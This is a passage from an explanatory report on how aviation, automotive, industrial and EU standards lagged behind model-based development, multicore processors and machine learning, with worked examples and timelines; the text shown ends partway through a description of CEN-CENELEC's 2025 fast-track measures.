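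DO-331 requires a team to review its simulation cases and results and also to meet the original objective, for example that the requirements comply with those of the system. Notes under four of the supplement's tables could give the impression that the review alone was enough. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2018) corrected this in a short paper almost seven years after the supplement came out. The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE and cannot change the standard, so the ambiguous notes stayed in the official text. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2024) has since released another paper on DO-331.

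According to EUROCAE's *Model-based development and verification supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012), DO-331 gives no guidance on models that engineers use only for verification, so it does not cover the simulated cabin. Yet if the simulated cabin warms up faster than a real one, the simulation may never reveal the fault in the valve controller.

### Model coverage

Model coverage measures how much of a model the tests have exercised, in order to find functions that no requirement calls for. The tests must be written from the requirements above the model, because tests written from the model itself would exercise the unwanted functions too and so wouldn't reveal them.

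For the valve, a tester working from the two written sentences might start the cabin at 18°C and at 26°C and confirm that it settles at 22°C. If the valve never reaches a limit in either test, the coverage report shows that s was never frozen. The team then has to work out why. EASA's interim guidance listed the possible remedies: add a test, amend the requirements, identify the element as deliberately deactivated, or remove it. Here the team should probably add both a requirement and a cold-morning test. EASA also suggested what coverage should count, including every condition in the model's logic and every transition between its operating modes.

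Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, points out that developers still need to measure coverage of the generated code even when tests fully cover the model. The generator can add code that corresponds to nothing in the model, such as a guard against division by zero.

### Trusting the code generator

A faulty code generator can put an error into every program it produces. A team that doesn't trust its generator can check the output as if a programmer had written it, but then it loses much of the saving from generating the code automatically. AdaCore's *TQL-1 Qualification of a Model-Based Code Generator* (2016) adds that these checks come after the model is finished, so a fault in the generated code can force engineers to change a sound model, its tests or even its requirements late in the project.

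The alternative is to qualify the tool, which means producing enough evidence about the generator that some checks on its output become unnecessary. Under DO-178B, a tool whose output went into the aircraft had to go through the same development process as the airborne software. That process suited code generators poorly, because a generator runs on an office computer, its developer may know nothing about the aircraft, and it can be much larger than the program it generates. *Building trust in a model-based automatic code generator*, published in Military Embedded Systems, estimates that traditional verification of a 100,000-line generator at the highest level might cost about $5 million.

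The committee therefore wrote DO-330 as a standalone document, which allows other industries to use it too. It contains a complete set of objectives for tools and separate processes for the people who build a tool and the people who use it. It applies equally to tools that have nothing to do with models, so it would have fit poorly inside DO-331.

DO-178C sets five tool qualification levels. A code generator for Level A software needs the strictest, TQL-1, and generators for Levels B, C and D need TQL-2, TQL-3 and TQL-4 respectively. A tool that only checks software needs TQL-4 or TQL-5, since it can miss an error but can't introduce one.

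A code generator does not have to be qualified if the team fully checks its output. A white paper from AdaCore, which sells a code generator, reports that six in ten companies writing high-integrity software either translated models by hand or processed the generated code further with other tools. It attributes this to the difficulty of adapting off-the-shelf generators to company coding rules, a problem that an earlier standard would not have solved.

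### Two decades of use before a standard

In the 1980s, Airbus engineers described control functions in an in-house diagram language, SAO (*Spécification Assistée par Ordinateur*). Researchers in Grenoble developed Lustre, a language that gives programs running in fixed cycles a precise mathematical meaning, and transferred it to industry in 1993, according to Verimag's *The Synchronous Language Lustre*. Lustre became the core of SCADE. Airbus used SCADE for the secondary flight controls of the A340-600 and in 2003 chose it to replace SAO on the A380, according to Esterel Technologies (2003), then SCADE's supplier. The A380 received its type certificate in December 2006, five years before DO-331 was published.

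| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | 1980s, at Airbus |
| First written concern from safety authorities | February 2003, CAST-15 |
| Interim guidance | Project papers before 2011, then EASA's general memorandum of 11 August 2011 |
| Final guidance | 13 December 2011, DO-331 |
| Official recognition | 19 July 2013 in the United States, September 2013 in Europe |

The lag was eight years and ten months counted from CAST-15, about three years shorter than for object orientation. The starting date is less certain, because CAST-15 was about merged requirements in general, and regulators had raised their questions about models in project papers that outsiders may never have seen. The delay was more than twenty years if counted from commercial use. The committee could have covered models in DO-178B, which RTCA published in 1992, because they were already in use, though they may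 have looked like one manufacturer's private method then.

### What the missing guidance cost

Despite the delay, generated code went into aircraft and brought large savings. Esterel Technologies said it saved 50% of the design cycle for the A340-600's secondary flight controls. ITEA, a European research programme that had sponsored a code generator, reported that when Airbus compared two similar developments, generating 75% of the code cut costs by a factor of three. Both organisations had an interest in promoting the method and may have overstated the gains, but Airbus clearly benefited from models without DO-331.

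Without general guidance, some companies had to negotiate each project separately, which was probably hardest for newcomers. A large manufacturer could settle the status of its models with the regulator once and reuse the answer. EASA had covered models in a certification review item and a separate memorandum before it wrote its general guidance, but a supplier outside those projects may have had little guidance to follow. The general memorandum came late but was still useful, because projects already committed to DO-178B would need it for several more years.

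Established companies also still had an advantage afterwards, because the FAA's 2017 circular lets them keep using model-based processes the agency has already accepted, while a newcomer has to adopt DO-178C and DO-331.

The technique remained difficult after the standard was published. Aviation Today's *Cooperation Key to DO-178 Update* (2012) reported a year later that companies trying one of the advanced techniques for the first time were finding it more of a challenge. Some companies also seem to have seen the supplements as extra work. A Forum for Aeronautical Software paper on drones argues against regarding them as a burden, because they let applicants take credit for these techniques. In 2011, the consultancy TMDewey had told EASA that the agency's interim memorandum was arguably "the document that ED-12C should have become". Although the comment covered the whole memorandum and singled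 out its section on object orientation, it suggests that a regulator's stopgap can be as good as the negotiated text that replaces it.

### Models in the car safety standard

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, appeared in November 2011, a month before DO-331. It was the first edition, so car makers never had to wait for an older car standard to accommodate models. Until then, they had no safety standard of their own and used the general standard IEC 61508.

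The 2011 edition covered models in notes to its software part and in an informative annex. DO-331 separates requirements from design, but the annex describes a single model that first specifies the function, then gains design detail and finally becomes the source of the code. A car maker could refine one diagram of the valve controller from specification to code, although it would still need safety requirements to check the diagram against.

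The car standard relies more on running the same inputs through the model and the code and comparing the results. It recommends this test at the lower two of its four integrity levels and highly recommends it at the top two. The test would catch a code generator's error that turned 0.5 into 0.05, but not a wrong number that an engineer had typed into the model.

ISO 26262 also makes tool qualification depend on whether later steps would catch a tool's mistakes. If they very probably would, the code generator needs no qualification, even for the most critical functions. In aviation, too, a team can avoid qualification by checking the output, but it must then do the full set of reviews and tests.

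The 2018 edition extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles and kept this approach to models. The 2011 edition had already let engineers measure structural coverage on the model, and the new edition explained that this could replace coverage of the source code if they had evidence that the two were equivalent. Aircraft developers must still measure coverage of the code.

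## Multicore processors in aircraft

A multicore processor is a chip with two or more cores, which can run separate programs at the same time. IBM introduced the first one in 2001, according to *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026). Multicore chips then became normal in computers, phones and cars. They reached aircraft about 20 years later.

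Aircraft suppliers wanted the extra computing power of multicore processors, but they also had little choice, because single-core processors were becoming scarce and suppliers buy too few chips to influence what manufacturers produce. Suppliers could usually do without object-oriented programming, but they couldn't avoid multicore processors if manufacturers stopped making single-core ones.

### How one program delays another

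A core works fastest on data in its cache, a small memory close to it. Fetching data from main memory takes much longer. Each core typically has a small cache of its own, but the cores share a larger cache, the main memory and the bus that carries data between them.

*Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) maps these shared parts on the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer. A program that reads a lot of data can push another program's data out of the shared cache. The second program then has to fetch that data from main memory, where its requests may queue behind the first program's. The private caches offer only limited protection because, on this chip, anything in a private cache must also be in the shared cache. When one core pushes an item out of the shared cache, another core can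 lose its private copy too. Regulators call a feature that can let programs interfere in this way an interference channel.

Certification relies on a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on its hardware, and interference makes this figure less reliable. Many aircraft programs have to finish by a deadline. In some systems, missing just one deadline can count as a catastrophic failure, according to *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems* (2017), a Thales report for the FAA by Mutuel, Jean and colleagues. When programs take turns on a single core, engineers can work out each program's worst case separately and check that it fits into its time slot with a margin. On a multicore chip, the worst case also depends on what the other cores are doing.

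In an example with invented numbers, a task has a deadline of 10 milliseconds (ms). When it runs alone on the chip, it spends 4 ms on calculation and makes 20,000 reads from main memory. Each read takes 100 nanoseconds (ns), so the reads add 2 ms and the task finishes in 6 ms.

A second core now starts a program that reads memory constantly. The program pushes some of the task's data out of the shared cache, so the task has to make 40,000 reads from main memory. The memory serves the two cores in turn, so each read takes 200 ns including the wait. The reads take 8 ms, and the task finishes after 12 ms. Khelassi and colleagues define slowdown as a task's running time with interference divided by its running time alone, so the slowdown here is 2.

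| Situation | Reads from main memory | Time per read | Total | Meets the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 20,000 | 100 ns | 6 ms | Yes |
| One memory-hungry neighbour | 40,000 | 200 ns | 12 ms | No |
| One neighbour, part of the cache reserved for the task | 20,000 | 200 ns | 8 ms | Yes |
| Three neighbours, part of the cache reserved | 20,000 | 400 ns | 12 ms | No |

Reserving part of the shared cache prevents the extra reads, but the task still has to wait for access to main memory, and it misses the deadline again when all four cores are active. The task's code is the same in every row, so a test of the task alone would pass. Even a 50% margin added to the measured 6 ms would be too small.

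On a real chip, engineers often can't do this arithmetic because they don't know how the chip decides whose request goes first. Manufacturers keep many of these details secret, and they have little reason to redesign their chips for aviation. As Mutuel and colleagues noted, a chip maker sees interference as a performance bottleneck, while an avionics supplier has to treat it as a malfunction. For some interference channels, engineers may be unable to find any upper limit on the delay.

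### From the first study to the final guidance

Avionics suppliers began to adopt multicore processors in the early 2010s, according to Ruiz's *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*. At the time, neither suppliers nor regulators had a consistent way to deal with interference. Thales studied the problem for EASA in 2012 and found it difficult to uncover a processor's internal mechanisms, according to Lynx's *Challenges Building Safe Multicore MCP Software Systems*.

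CAST, the regulators' group, issued its first paper on multicore processors, CAST-32, in 2014. The paper listed 24 objectives, according to Wind River's *Multi-core is Ready for Takeoff*. Embedded Computing Design's *Multi-Core Ready to Become Airborne* reports that CAST-32 covered processors with at most two active cores. EASA and the FAA agreed on a common text in 2015 and began applying it in January 2016 through papers for individual projects.

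CAST-32A, *Multi-core Processors*, replaced the first paper in November 2016. It cut the number of objectives to ten and dropped the two-core limit. Like earlier CAST papers, it had no official status. (Rapita Systems' *What is CAST-32A?* misdates it to November 2006.)

EASA may have put its concerns in writing before 2014. It issued a certification review item the first time an applicant used a multicore processor in an aircraft or engine, and later developed this into a generic version. *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020) reports that EASA declined Avionics International's request for the generic version and would not say when it was written, because the date could reveal which project had led to it.

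The article's title was too optimistic. EASA and the FAA opened a consultation on a joint draft only in October 2020, with EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2020-09* (2020). EASA planned a decision for the second quarter of 2021 but issued the final text, AMC 20-193, in January 2022. The FAA's version, AC 20-193, followed two years later.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | From 2001 |
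| First written concern from safety authorities | 2014, CAST-32, after the 2012 study for EASA |
| Interim guidance | CAST-32 itself, project papers, then CAST-32A in November 2016 |
| Final guidance | 26 January 2022 in Europe, 8 January 2024 in the United States |
| Official recognition | The same dates |

The lag was seven to eight years in Europe and nine to ten in the United States, or about two years longer if counted from the Thales study. Recognition took no extra time because the regulators published the guidance themselves.

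Regulators wrote these documents with help from industry. None of them is a consensus standard, and no ISO or IEC committee voted on them. EASA drafted AMC 20-193 with the FAA, without a formal rulemaking group. Thales carried out studies for both agencies, and applicants tried the objectives on real projects. Chip designers, software suppliers and avionics developers had been working on the problem together since 2008, in a group founded by the chip maker NXP.

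Companies could comment on the draft as well. EASA received 229 comments from 20 organisations on a package that also covered lightning and radio interference. None of them disagreed with the proposal, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2022/001/R* (2022).

### What applicants have to show

The guidance applies when two or more cores are active and the chip, or at least one program on it, is at Level A, B or C. It exempts cores that run the same program in lockstep so that the system can compare their results.

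An applicant first names the exact chip, states how many cores will be active and explains how the programs will share its resources. The applicant must also settle the chip's configuration, including the speed of each core and the division of any shared cache. Energy-saving features need attention because they can slow a core or switch it off during flight.

The applicant must then identify the interference channels that could affect the software and verify that the chosen remedies work. In the example above, the shared cache and the route to main memory are both channels. Reserving part of the cache addresses interference there, and allowing only two active cores keeps interference on the memory route within acceptable limits. Engineers must do the same for any channel they discover late in the project. At Levels A and B, the applicant must also show that the programs' combined demands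 do not exceed what the chip can supply, even in the worst case.

Under the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), engineers normally determine worst-case execution times by analysis and confirm them on the real chip with all the software running. They may test a program separately if they have shown that interference with it is under control. They may test every program separately if the platform has robust partitioning, meaning no program can exceed its share of time or other resources, whatever the other cores are doing. Partitioning is hard to achieve, but without it a change to one program could force a supplier to retest several others. Simulators are a poor substitute for these tests because they are unlikely to reproduce the chip's hidden mechanisms.

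At Level C, an applicant can often skip the interference analysis, but then has to test all the programs together.

At Levels A and B, applicants must also work out how the processor could fail and must contain the effects of any failure within the equipment. They can do so with a safety net, such as a monitor outside the chip that detects a late result and switches to a backup.

The guidance sets no numerical limit on slowdown and prescribes no method for finding interference channels. Sharp and colleagues say its drafters intentionally stated the "what" and left out the "how".

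### What changed after 2016

The final text differs little from CAST-32A. EASA and the FAA proposed to turn their existing project guidance into official documents with "only minor revisions", and Sharp and colleagues found no change of position from the CAST paper. Applicants must now identify during planning where they may need a safety net. The regulators added a note that a program can interfere with itself if parts of it run on different cores. They also moved one objective, on accidental changes to critical settings, into separate guidance on electronic hardware.

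CAST-32A did not cover dynamic allocation, in which the operating system moves programs between cores during flight. The final guidance does not cover it either, but applicants now have a way to argue for a limited form of it, such as letting the software switch between a few fixed arrangements that they have qualified in advance.

The guidance also leaves out simultaneous multithreading, which lets one physical core run several streams of instructions at once. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) excludes it because the issue is not specific to multicore processors. The FAA makes the same point but adds that the knowledge and experience of industry and regulators are "currently insufficient" for guidance.

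CAST-32A had already excluded the technique, under the name hyperthreading, and asked applicants to tell their regulator if they planned to use it. During the consultation, the UK regulator, the CAA (2020), pointed out that EASA's project paper contained a similar instruction. The final text instead asks applicants to explain how they will keep the processor's behaviour predictable.

Rapita Systems overstates the changes in its comparison. It says CAST-32A included guidance on multithreading and describes the exemption for graphics processors and other co-processors as new, but CAST-32A already contained that exemption.

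### Multicore aircraft in practice

By February 2020, before the final guidance was issued, both regulators had approved systems with multicore processors. EASA told Avionics International that most suppliers enabled only some of the cores and rarely used dynamic allocation. Experience remained limited for some time after CAST-32A. In undated slides that mention the paper, Uhrig, an Airbus researcher, wrote that a single dual-core processor from another company was flying "by accident".

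In September 2024, eight months after the FAA published its guidance, Collins Aerospace announced the first FAA approval of a fully enabled multicore processor, in a cockpit display. According to ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024), the display offers 75% more capability than traditional single-core processors, which is less than one might expect from a chip with at least two working cores. Thales (2024) told a workshop that its shared avionics computers had reached the limits of single-core processing and that using several cores "becomes mandatory".

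Current practice still favours simple arrangements. Ruiz, who works for AdaCore, recommends assigning every task permanently to one core. Tasks on different cores sometimes need the same data, and a lock makes them take turns. If the lock serves cores in order of arrival, the longest possible wait for it is

B = (n − 1) × C

where n is the number of cores and C is the longest time any core holds the lock. With four cores and a longest hold of 20 microseconds, no core waits more than 60 microseconds. AdaCore sells the software that Ruiz describes, but the formula shows why fixed arrangements appeal to certifiers. It covers only waiting at the lock, however, and delays in the cache or memory can make C itself longer.

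Those hardware delays remain hard to predict. Khelassi and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to estimate a program's slowdown, and it reached 72% accuracy, up from 42% in their first attempt. In tests on one type of calculation, the model never underestimated the slowdown. But they worked on a Raspberry Pi, and even for that common board, they could describe some parts only roughly because documentation was missing.

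Assessors are still working out how to judge the evidence. Sharp and colleagues, from QinetiQ, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the British defence ministry's research laboratory, held workshops to agree on what each objective meant and what to ask applicants. They found no single solution. They also warned that a badly used safety net can weaken the case that a system is safe, and reported that the British military still regards safety-critical multicore processors as novel.

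### Voting or missing knowledge

There was no ballot, so formal voting can't explain the delay. The regulators still had to agree with each other, but the FAA and EASA had done so by 2015, about a year after CAST-32.

A lack of technical knowledge better explains the early years. *Deterministic Platform Software for Hard Real-Time Systems Using Multi-Core COTS* (2015), by Girbal, Jean and colleagues at Thales, still described interference as difficult to foresee and manage. CAST's original two-core limit probably reflected the same uncertainty. The regulators could hardly have written sound objectives much earlier. The FAA gives lack of knowledge as a reason for leaving out multithreading.

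It explains the delay after 2016 less well, because by then the regulators had an agreed text and changed little in it. Some of the wait was useful. EASA decided to make the guidance permanent because it had worked well on certification projects, and that experience took time to gather. But this can hardly account for all five years between CAST-32A and AMC 20-193, and even less for the two years the FAA then took to publish a nearly identical document.

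The regulators may have felt little urgency because applicants could already get approval through project papers. EASA also combined the multicore text with its revisions on lightning and radio interference, so work on one subject could delay the others. The rulemaking task dates from July 2015, but it covers regular updates in general, so that date doesn't show when the multicore drafting began.

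The regulators could probably have made the 2016 objectives official much sooner and revised them later, because they left the method of compliance to applicants. Holding back official guidance while suppliers learn how to comply makes more sense when regulators intend to prescribe a method.

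## Machine learning in aircraft, cars and industrial safety systems

Multicore processors made a program's running time hard to predict, but people still wrote the program. In machine learning, engineers collect examples, and a training program derives the software's behaviour from them. The result is called a model. It is often a neural network, which is a long chain of simple sums. The training program adjusts the weights, which are the multipliers in these sums, until the outputs match the examples. Aircraft makers want such models for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as recognising a runway in a camera image.

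In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society, set up a joint committee to write an aviation standard for machine learning. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

### Why coverage and traceability fail

Suppose a camera system has to recognise a runway from two measurements, each between 0 and 1: how many straight edges the picture contains and how bright it is. Engineers train the smallest possible network on a set of photographs, and the finished code has two lines:

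```
score = 2 * edges + 4 * brightness - 3;
runway = (score > 0);
```

A runway in sunshine, with edges at 0.6 and brightness at 0.8, scores 1.4, so the program reports a runway. A field on a dull day, with edges at 0.1 and brightness at 0.3, scores −1.6, and the program correctly reports no runway. These two tests run both lines of the program and produce both outcomes, which is enough structural coverage even for Level A. But at dusk, when brightness falls to 0.2, the same runway scores −1 and the program misses it.

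The code implements exactly what the training produced. The photographs happened to show runways in sunshine and fields on dull days, so the training program gave brightness too much weight. A reviewer can trace the two lines to the requirement "recognise a runway", but no requirement explains the 2, the 4 or the −3, and a real network can have millions of such numbers.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Coverage is therefore nearly always complete and provides almost no information about the network's behaviour.

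The joint committee first compared the existing aviation standards with the way engineers develop machine learning. It published the results in SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which also outlined what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee found the traditional methods insufficient on their own.

### What replaces traceability

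EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives the fullest public account of the new method. The draft standard shares the paper's main ideas.

Developers first define the model's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work. For the runway detector, these might include the distance, the angle of approach, the weather and the light. The permitted range of one condition can depend on another. For example, the developers could accept dim light only at short range. If they had specified that brightness could fall to 0.1, they would probably have noticed that all their runway photographs were taken in sunny weather. The aircraft can also use this definition to monitor whether conditions in flight match those the model was built for.

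The developers then require data that covers the whole domain in realistic proportions and is correctly labelled. They keep separate data sets for training, tuning and final testing. They also record how they produced each version of the model from the raw data, so that an investigator can trace a fault to the data, although not to a line of code.

Finally, they verify the trained model by measuring its performance on examples not used in training and checking that small changes to the input don't disrupt its output. They also estimate how well the results will hold in service, which is called generalisation and is the hardest step.

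Some simple statistics show why. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n independent test images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 images without a mistake, engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. They would need 300,000 images to show a rate below one in 100,000, and three billion to show one below one in a billion. Aviation regulators usually expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Errors per image are not the same as failures per hour, and other equipment can catch some mistakes, but testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough for the most critical uses. The calculation also assumes that the test images are typical of what the camera will see, so testing only on sunny photographs would not show how well the system works at dusk.

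A model that passes these checks still has to run on an aircraft's computer, which may be much less powerful than the one used for training. Engineers may have to round the weights, which could push a score from just above zero to just below it. The draft standard therefore has a W-shaped process made up of two Vs. The first runs from the model's requirements through data and training to verification of the model. The second covers implementation on the aircraft's hardware, where DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, still apply. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, checking each software or hardware item alone can't confirm that the installed model matches the trained one, so engineers have to check this in the complete system or software.

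### What the aviation standard leaves out

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, explains that the first edition of the standard covers only a small part of machine learning. This edition applies to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. Training must end before approval, so a system that keeps learning in service is out of scope. The committee also left out information security and human factors, which other subgroups are working on.

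Developers are not allowed to use the standard for software above Level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, which cover catastrophic and hazardous failures. EASA set the same limit in its concept paper because it lacked ways to show compliance with some of the harder objectives at those levels. Developers can't get around the limit by assigning the model a lower level than the function it belongs to.

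The first edition leaves reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, to the second. The slides don't mention large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, but in practice the first edition excludes them. A language model with fixed weights would satisfy the ban on learning in service, but developers usually train these models partly by reinforcement learning, and predicting the next word in unlabelled text is hardly supervised learning in the ordinary sense. An aircraft supplier who bought one would also struggle to document its training data.

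EASA has been more explicit. Its 2024 concept paper left language models to later editions. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the rules EASA proposed in November 2025 also leave generative AI for later. EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of the concept paper in June, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and systems that act without a person present. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) says the draft also allows ready-made language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be.

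### Missed dates

The committee was supposed to publish its first document, the comparison with existing standards, within six months. The document came out on 30 April 2021, at least sixteen months after the committee was formed.

In mid-2025, EUROCAE still expected to publish ED-324 by the end of that year. By August it had moved the target to June 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now gives a date of 31 December 2026 and lists the document as a draft, with a meeting planned for 7 December. A collection of worked examples, once due in the second quarter of 2026, is now due in June 2027.

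SAE's first ballot ended on 7 April 2025, four years after the 2021 comparison. It drew about 1,800 comments, almost eight times as many as EASA received on its multicore package. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited further comments from August to mid-September, and SAE planned another ballot for March 2026. If the committee meets its current target, the stage after the first ballot will take nearly 21 months.

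ED-324's title has also become more modest. In the 2025 consultation it was a "Process Standard" for certifying products that implement AI, and EUROCAE now lists it as "considerations" for equipment that uses machine learning.

The narrow scope seems to have saved little time. Seven years after the committee was formed, it had yet to publish a standard for frozen models in less critical functions. A broader standard would probably have taken even longer, especially if the members had insisted on settling Levels A and B first. Narrowing the scope may have made agreement possible, but it also postponed some of the work. The committee's study of what reinforcement learning would require is not due until June 2027, and the second edition will come after that.

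### What regulators did meanwhile

EASA went ahead without waiting for the committee, publishing its first AI roadmap in 2020 and its first concept paper in December 2021. A second roadmap followed in May 2023 and an expanded concept paper in March 2024. The expanded paper covers more than the draft standard, including unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled data), which EASA will at first accept only at Level D. It also covers human factors and ethics. But EASA could publish the paper without a ballot, and does not present it as definitive guidance.

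Applicants can use EASA's 2024 concept paper through certification review items, the project papers that EASA also used for models and multicore processors. The agency is now turning the concept paper into rules under a plan called *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The first proposal is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Its consultation was meant to last three months but closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). AIN expected a second proposal in 2026 that would adapt the general requirements to each area of aviation (*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025), but it had not appeared by September.

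The FAA started later and has worked from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed more computing power. The pilot still makes the decision, so the software is only Level D. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an issue paper on how the company could show compliance. The project shows that existing procedures can handle a trained network when little depends on it, but it is weaker evidence about a network that guides a landing. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports research that ended in September 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify the technology.

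| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | During the 2010s |
| First written concern from safety authorities | 2020, EASA's first roadmap |
| Interim guidance | December 2021, EASA's first concept paper, then the 2024 edition and project papers |
| Final guidance | None yet; ED-324 is due on 31 December 2026 |
| Official recognition | None yet |

The lag will be between six and seven years if ED-324 appears on time. That is slightly shorter than the lag for multicore processors in Europe, but the multicore guidance covers Levels A and B.

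Regulators may not automatically accept the standard as a means of compliance. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for running neural networks, predicts that they will accept it. But Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, report that both EASA and the FAA have reservations. EASA worries that the standard will come too late for EASA's own rules. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model instead of how the finished model performs. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, the confidence in that figure and the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the installed system meets them.

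The FAA has a point, because a test at dusk would expose the faulty runway detector directly, while a careful process would catch the fault only if someone had thought to list dusk. But the tester also has to think of dusk, and a written operating domain helps with that. The two kinds of evidence work best together, and an applicant who must satisfy both regulators will probably need both.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI favours industry standards partly because they can adapt faster to new technology. So far, EASA's concept papers have adapted faster than ED-324.

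### Industrial machinery

IEC 61508, the general safety standard, contains very little about AI. Its 1998 and 2010 editions list artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults. They make no recommendation for or against it at the lowest of the four safety integrity levels and mark it "not recommended" at the other three. A developer who uses it at those three levels must justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement. The entry doesn't address a trained network that performs the safety function itself, so it isn't a general ban on AI, though it is easily mistaken for one.

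ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, fills part of the gap. SC 42, the committee that also writes general AI standards, published it in January 2024, seven months late. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

These uses carry quite different risks. If a neural network steers a factory robot and a conventional switch cuts the power whenever someone opens the gate, safety depends mainly on the switch, which engineers can certify by the old method. If the network itself has to detect the person, engineers need the new kind of evidence.

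TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. Still, industrial suppliers had it a year before IEC published its detailed report on object-oriented software, a much older technique.

SC 42 is now writing a successor, TS 22440, as a series of technical specifications. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* notes that engineers are meant to use Part 1 with existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series applies to all types of AI unless it says otherwise, though its detailed material concerns machine learning. Its scope is far broader than that of ED-324, but because it relies on other standards, it can leave more of the difficult questions to them.

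According to ISO/IEC's project records for each part, both titled *Artificial intelligence*, work on Part 1 formally began on 6 May 2024, four months after TR 5469 came out, and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

### Cars

ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and AI in road vehicles. It sets requirements for conformity and explains how to apply ISO 26262, the car safety standard, to AI systems. Because it is a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, the committee will have to convert or withdraw it by 2030.

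*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel discussion among car, robotics and safety specialists, who noted that many standards date from before physical systems that learn became common. Companies may still not know what evidence regulators and customers will accept. The panel wanted to keep established methods such as hazard analysis and extend them to cover data and changes in performance over time. The aviation committee is trying to do much the same, and it drew on earlier work in other industries, including UL 4600, a 2020 standard for autonomous products.

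The car and industrial committees published sooner partly because they chose lighter formats. Their documents give engineers a common starting point, but a supplier may still have to persuade an assessor or customer that following them is enough. ED-324 is meant to settle that question with the regulator in advance, so its drafters have more to agree on before publishing.

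## The European standards for the EU AI Act

The standards for the EU's AI Act have the same purpose as ED-324, but they cover many more uses. The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in a product covered by an existing product law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices.

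The Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to manage the risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, let people oversee the software and make the rankings accurate. It doesn't specify how accurate they must be. The standards are meant to turn such duties into technical specifications. If the company follows a standard that the Commission has cited, it gets the presumption of conformity.

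The European Commission says in its published answers on AI standards that it has requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is writing the standards.

### Two missed deadlines

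The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Act was not published until July 2024, so for more than a year the experts were drafting standards for a law that could still change. The original deadline for the standards was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

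The closest international standard for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. JTC 21 couldn't simply adopt it because the Commission had decided that its concept of risk and its overall objective differed too much from the Act's.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that they had found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

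JTC 21 missed the Commission's original deadline for the standards. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one based on the final Act and moved the deadline to August, which JTC 21 also missed.

### The shortcut of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on measures to speed up development of the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary.

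Normally, working groups write a European standard, which then goes through an enquiry vote and a final vote, much as at ISO. Anyone can comment during the enquiry through a national standards body, and the committee deals with the comments before the last vote, called the Formal Vote. The boards changed this in two ways:

- A small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive the texts only for information and final comments.
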